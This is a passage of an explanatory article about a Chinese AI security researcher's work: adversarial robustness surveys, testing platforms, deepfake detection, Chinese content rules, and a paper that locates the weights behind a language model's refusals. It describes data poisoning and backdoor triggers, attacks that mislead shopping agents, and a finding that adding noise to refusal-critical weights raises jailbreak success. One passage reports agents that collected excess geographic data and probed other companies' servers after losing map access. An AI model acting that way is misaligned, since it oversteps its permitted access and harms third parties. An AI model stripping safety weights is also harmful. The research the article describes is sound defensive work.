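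There is still no general robust boundary. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy against the worst attack was below that of random guessing. Researchers can train one model against several kinds of change, but this also seems to lower accuracy. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) includes two CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture. The one trained against a single kind of change classified 8,706 of 10,000 unaltered images correctly, and the one trained against three kinds classified 8,174 correctly.

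Later tests cast doubt on a conjecture that Ren and colleagues repeated in the survey, that a model able to resist PGD would resist a wide range of similar attacks. *Auto-ART* recounts that Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 defended models and found that the accuracy of most was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported. PGD depends on a well-chosen step size, and a poor choice can make a model seem more robust than it is.

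More recent studies have also tested whether robust models classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but this is weak evidence because exactly one model in each pair had to match each choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

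### What the survey left out

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022) take a broader view of security in a later survey with the same main title, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*. They model their account on "advanced persistent threats", which are long, well-funded break-ins such as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program. They divide an attack into five stages: studying the model's weaknesses, making basic adversarial examples, extending them to harder settings, using them in practice and hiding the changes from people. They also describe five parallel stages of defense, from proofs of robustness to detectors that catch any adversarial examples that get through.

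Ren and colleagues group methods mainly by technique, which makes it easier to see how each one works. Zhou and colleagues make it easier to see how defenses could work together, and they list DAA among the basic attacks. Their comparison with break-ins is loose in places, though. For example, a burglar wipes off fingerprints at the end, while an attacker usually limits how visible a change is while making it.

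More importantly, Zhou and colleagues give much more attention to training. They cover poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. For example, someone could add mislabeled photographs to a training set so that a model mistakes any stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. Ren and colleagues describe one attack of this kind but otherwise focus on models after training. A company that downloads training data from the internet would find a more complete list of its risks in the later survey.

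Neither survey could cover much about today's language models, because Ren and colleagues published theirs more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and Zhou and colleagues published theirs within weeks of its release. The text attacks in the 2020 survey misspell or replace a few words so that a classifier labels a negative comment as positive.

The survey's definition of an adversarial example also fits chatbots poorly, because it requires an altered input that closely resembles a harmless original and a correct label that the model fails to predict. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison may use a long story that resembles no harmless original, and there is no single correct reply.

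The older attacks are still relevant when a language model works as an agent and acts on what it sees. If an agent buys groceries from photographs on a website, a seller could alter a picture so that the agent spends its user's money on the wrong product. The same mistake in an image classifier would only produce a wrong label. *Auto-ART* cites research that found such weaknesses in agents that handle both images and text, including in how they locate things in pictures and use tools.

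## Testing AI systems and public positions on governance

Companies that buy AI systems can rarely carry out the attacks described in the 2020 survey themselves, so they depend on others to test them. Institutions that Ren has led or helped to lead have since released a white paper on the risks, two testing platforms and many papers on current models. Ren personally seems to have said far less about how governments should regulate AI.

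### A white paper with Ant Group

In December 2020, Zhejiang University's cyberspace research institute and Ant Group released the *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper (2020)*. It is almost 60,000 words long and took nearly a year to research and write (Zhejiang University, 2020). It covers threats to AI models, their data and the computer systems that host them. For example, an attacker could try to fool a shop's face-payment machine by wearing specially printed glasses, slipping mislabeled faces into the training data or breaking into the server.

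The white paper assesses existing research by application and threat model, and proposes a systematic security solution for AI applications. The two institutions hoped to eventually develop "provably safe artificial intelligence". That was a distant goal, since Ren's survey of the same year had found provable defenses impractical. Such proofs also would not protect against a hacked server.

Ren and Tao Wei, a vice president of Ant, co-directed the laboratory that produced the white paper. The university and the company had set up the laboratory in 2019 as part of a joint financial technology center. The announcement does not list the white paper's authors, so the paper is better evidence of the laboratory's position than of Ren's.

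Ant had a commercial interest in the subject. Ant Group's 2019 presentation *Privacy and Personal Information Protection in the Fintech Industry* calls financial technology a "data-intensive industry" and stresses how heavily China regulates its use of data. The data include people's accounts, credit records and transactions, as well as guesses about their habits and investment plans. A payments company has good reason to want an accurate account of how criminals fool AI, but it also has reason to prefer technical remedies, which let it keep using the data, to limits on what it may collect.

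Such partnerships were common. In the same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published an AI security framework, *人工智能安全框架（2020年）* (魏, 魏 and colleagues, 2020). Baidu, Tencent and two other companies helped write it under the industry ministry's guidance. With four companies involved, each probably had less influence than Ant, the university's only partner.

### AIcert and the testing of large models

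AIcert is a platform for testing the security of AI systems. The 杭州高新区(滨江)区块链与数据安全研究院 (2024), a Hangzhou institute that Zhejiang University and the local government founded in 2023, describes five layers of tests: data quality, algorithms, models, software frameworks and whole systems.

Suppose a power company uses a model to find cracked insulators in drone photographs. Some training photographs may be mislabeled, or the training algorithm may lack a property its designers assumed. The model may miss a crack when someone slightly alters the picture, the software library that runs the model may contain a bug, and the server may have a weak password. Testing the model alone would catch only its failure on altered pictures, not the other four problems.

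The institute names six organizations that have deployed AIcert in demonstrations, including China Southern Power Grid, the shopping site Taobao and Hangzhou's "City Brain", which manages urban data. The State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security (区块链与数据安全全国重点实验室) credits Ren with leading AIcert's development. It reports that the platform grew out of nationally funded research projects and that the Chinese Institute of Electronics chose it as an "excellent case" at a conference in July 2024. The award is weak evidence of quality, partly because Ren has close ties to this society and was on its council by July 2026, according to 新浪科技 (Sina Tech).

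The public descriptions of AIcert come from its developers and include no test scores, such as the share of planted flaws the platform finds or how often it raises a false alarm. The list of users does not show how well the platform works, because a company can install a testing platform without checking whether it misses anything. Beihang University in Beijing has put documentation online for a comparable platform, which makes that platform much easier for outsiders to examine. It is part of an open-source project that covers image classification, speech recognition and sentiment analysis of text.

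In August 2024, the Hangzhou institute announced that the city had approved a project led by Ren on testing large models. The project's premise was that China lacked automated ways to test them. It is supposed to develop tests for a model's data, its software framework and the content it generates, and to try out those tests in finance. No results appear to be public.

One planned test is for "AIGC compliance", meaning whether AI-generated content follows the rules. In China these rules cover much more than security. A national standards committee issued requirements in February 2024 that list more than 30 risks, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Some risks, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal information, worry regulators in many countries. Others reflect Chinese censorship, and the requirements include guidelines on how a model should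 answer questions about China's political system and history. A model could therefore lose points on a compliance test for giving an accurate answer, and a good score would not necessarily mean the model resists attacks.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025), the national standard that followed, took effect on November 1, 2025. It has chapters on training data, models and security measures, but none specifically on software frameworks or host systems, two of AIcert's five layers. An annex on assessment methods, for reference only, takes up more than half of its pages.

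The effect of such rules depends heavily on who does the testing. Jia Kai, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, pointed out that the 2024 requirements were not mandatory and their effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside evaluators used them. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the 2025 standard, similarly cautions that fierce competition and the rapid release of new models may make the stricter measures hard to enforce.

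A test result can also go out of date quickly. At a national cybersecurity forum in September 2026, Yun Xiaochun, chief scientist of Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, argued that people who secure AI supply chains should watch how the components change as well as what they are. 大众新闻's *AI向前，安全必须先行* (2026) summed this up as a move from one-off testing to continuous assurance. In the power company's case, an update to the software library could invalidate last month's test even if nobody had changed the model. Yun has ties to Ren's circle, having been a deputy chair of the State Key Laboratory's academic committee in 2024.

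### Detecting deepfakes with DFscan

DFscan is a tool for detecting deepfakes, which are pictures and videos forged by AI. Zhejiang University's *Achievements Released by the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security* (2024) describes it as a way to spot video fraud, protect face recognition systems and find forged videos of prominent people.

Users upload images or videos through a web page, or connect their own software to the service. DFscan cuts videos into frames, crops the faces and passes them to several groups of detection models. Each group combines its models' scores, giving some more weight than others, and DFscan merges the groups' results into one score. It compares this score with a threshold to decide whether the material is fake. The report gives this verdict, the confidence of each group and, for videos, results for individual segments. The developers' account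 is inconsistent about whether DFscan can also mark the forged area and identify the forgery method, listing both functions first as existing features and later as future ones.

The team trained DFscan on tens of millions of real and forged items, which it took from 15 public datasets and generated with more than 20 forgery programs. It compressed, rotated and blurred many of them, because a video that has passed through several messaging apps looks different from the original. For prominent people, the team also uses genuine pictures as a reference, because a face recognition network may still separate a forged face from the real person's face when the forgery looks right to a viewer.

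DFscan's developers report that it did better than several well-known open-source detectors on 20,000 images from public face-swap datasets. They also report an average accuracy above 90% on material from generators including Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Sora.

An average can hide a serious weakness, since a detector with 99% accuracy on three generators and 65% on a fourth would still average 90.5%. The face-swap test may also have been too easy because its images came from public datasets, and detectors often do much better on datasets like those they were trained on, a problem the developers stress. Both tests date from the spring of 2024, so they are poor evidence of how DFscan would perform against the generators of late 2026.

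Even at 90% accuracy, most of DFscan's alarms would be false in everyday uses where fakes are rare. DFscan sets its threshold at the "equal error rate", where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. Suppose both shares are 10% and a bank checks 10,000 video calls, 10 of which are fake. DFscan would catch 9 of the fakes but also flag 999 genuine calls, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The bank could use DFscan to decide which calls need a second check, but it could not refuse service to everyone flagged.

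In *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* (2026), Li, a law professor at Zhejiang University, lists four ways to authenticate content: looking for patterns that generators leave behind, searching for matching content, attaching information about its origin and adding a digital watermark. DFscan uses the first, while regulators currently tend to combine the last two.

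China's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025), issued by four government agencies, provides for both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a legal critique of these measures, finds that they give overlapping duties to different parties, set uneven standards and lack remedies.

Labels also do little to stop criminals, who have no reason to add them. In 2024, fraudsters used a deepfake of a senior manager in a video conference to steal nearly 200 million Hong Kong dollars from a company. A detector might have helped. Another possibility is to prove that a picture is genuine. At the September 2026 forum, the cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun described work at Shandong University on verifying images with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. This avoids having to recognize images from each new generator, but a genuine photograph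 without a proof would remain in doubt.

### Finding the weights behind a model's refusals

Ren's group also tries to make models safer. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), Qi, Wu and colleagues looked for the weights that matter most when a language model refuses harmful requests. Ren is the last author, and the corresponding author, Tianhang Zheng, was first author of the two 2018 attack papers. Unlike AIcert, this work comes with detailed scores and public code.

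A clinic may fine-tune a model (train it further) on medical questions and find that the model has become more likely to help with harmful requests. If the clinic knew which weights the refusals depended on, it could leave those weights unchanged.

The team first defines a model's safety, S(θ), as the average score of its answers to harmful requests, where θ stands for the weights. A second model acts as judge, and an answer's score is the probability the judge gives to its being safe. The importance of a single weight θᵢ, which the team calls its expected safety impact (ESI), is

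ESI(θᵢ) = |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|

The gradient ∂S/∂θᵢ measures how strongly safety responds to a small change in the weight. The standard deviation σ(θᵢ) estimates how far the weight is likely to move. A weight with a gradient of 4 and a σ of 0.01 scores 0.04, while one with a gradient of 1 and a σ of 0.1 scores 0.1. The second weight matters more, although ranking by gradient alone would put it lower.

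The gradient is hard to compute because a language model produces text as separate tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tiny change in a model weight usually has no effect on which token is chosen, but occasionally it changes the token and the judge's score jumps. Qi and colleagues replace each chosen token with a weighted blend of possible tokens, which changes smoothly. They also match identical tokens in the two models' vocabularies so that the judge can process the blend.

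To check the ranking, the team added random noise to the top 1% of weights in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The share of requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. Noise in a random 1% of the weights raised it only to 15.6%, and noise in the weights chosen by the best earlier ranking method raised it to 37.6%. The critical weights were mostly in the middle layers of ordinary models and the late layers of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token.

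The team then used the ranking in two ways. The first, Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET), trains only the top 1% of weights on examples of safe answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded against a Llama 3 model without safety training, before and after 100 training steps. WildJailbreak is another collection of harmful requests, and SafeLoRA was the best of the earlier methods in the comparison.

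| Test | Before | Random 1% of weights | SafeLoRA | SET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 41.2 | 34.8 | 22.1 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 62.5 | 55.6 | 37.4 | 19.1 |

The paper reports some of its figures inconsistently. For a second set of training examples, it gives SET's result on HarmBench as 5.2% in one place and 9.1% in another, though either would be a large improvement.

The clinic needs the second method, Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), which freezes the critical weights and trains only the 10% with the lowest scores. After training on news articles, Llama 3 classified 90.5% of them correctly, up from 78.0%, while harmful requests succeeded 15.8% of the time on HarmBench, up from 15.0%. Training a random 10% of the weights improved accuracy nearly as much, but harmful requests then succeeded 25.4% of the time.

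According to the paper's abstract, SPA reduces safety by no more than 1%, but the results show that the share of WildJailbreak requests that models answered rose by up to 2 percentage points, compared with 15 to 18 points when random weights were trained. SPA can only preserve the safety that a model already has. One of the models was already unsafe, answering 58% of the WildJailbreak requests before the training and about 60% afterwards.

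SPA protects against accidental loss of safeguards, and its threat model does not include deliberate attempts to remove them. Someone with a copy of the weights can train those that SPA would freeze. The main tests used existing collections of requests, not attacks designed against the newly tuned models. Many defenses in the 2020 survey failed only when attackers adapted to them. The largest model the team tuned had 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well either method would work on today's leading models.

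### What Ren has said in public

Public statements about AI security in Ren's own name seem to be few. The clearest is the abstract of a talk at the IEEE/CIC ICCC, a 2024 communications conference in China. In *Data Security*, Ren (2024) argued that the ability to develop and use data had become an essential indicator of how competitive companies and countries are. Ren also warned that data faced a high risk of leaks, damage and privacy breaches. The technologies Ren said could help included differential privacy, multi-party computation, privacy-preserving machine learning and large language model security.

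The claim about competitiveness is economic, and Ren's technical work does not test it. But the claim fits official policy. In June 2024 Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, promoted privacy-preserving computation as a way to make data "usable but not visible". Ren has also led a case study of "trusted data spaces", in which organizations share data under agreed controls. This suggests that Ren wants data to circulate under protection.

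The warning about leaks has much better evidence behind it. *守住数据安全底线，推动人工智能有序发展* (Chen Bing and Wang Bingjiao, 2026) describes a recent attack on Mercor, a company that labels training data for AI developers, after which 4 terabytes of data went up for auction on the dark web. The technologies on Ren's list can limit such damage. Multi-party computation, for example, lets organizations compute a joint result without showing each other their data. But these methods have drawbacks, such as the loss of accuracy under local differential privacy.

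Chen and Wang, both at Nankai University, instead argue that protecting databases is no longer enough, because models absorb information from data and AI agents can act on their own. In one of their examples, agents that were supposed to look up directions in parks lost access to a map service, then collected more geographic data than the task required and probed other companies' servers. Encryption would not have stopped them. Chen and Wang recommend lists of permitted destinations, logs of what agents do, automatic shutoffs, and clearer rules on collecting training data from the internet.

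Ren's fourth item, the security of language models, is broad enough to include such agents, but the abstract does not mention them. It also contains no position on licensing AI models, pausing their development or any other regulation.

The State Key Laboratory's website has also reposted commentaries from government accounts on governing generative AI, including one that cites Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. The laboratory's news listing gives no author for them, so they are not evidence of Ren's opinions.

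### Seats on advisory bodies

By July 2026, Ren was a member of two national bodies on data. One of them, the National Data Expert Advisory Committee, held its first meeting in Beijing in December 2024. The State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security reported that the meeting stressed the role of experts in government decisions. The government does not have to follow the committee's advice.

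The other body is the national technical committee for data standards. The authorities published its proposed membership in August 2024, with Liu Liehong, a government official, as chair. Members of such committees normally comment and vote on draft standards, which gives Ren more direct influence than an advisory seat would, though only one vote among many. A separate cybersecurity committee issued the 2024 requirements for generative AI, and Ren's seat on the data committee brings no vote there.

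Ren is also a member of Zhejiang's political consultative conference, an advisory assembly whose members can submit proposals to the provincial authorities but cannot pass laws. Less formal contacts with officials may matter as much. In August 2024 the head of the industry ministry's data security division visited the State Key Laboratory to learn about its work on AI and data security. The Chinese profile of Ren's former school lists an industry ministry laboratory for security and privacy standards and a research base for international cyberspace governance designated by the internet regulator and the education ministry.
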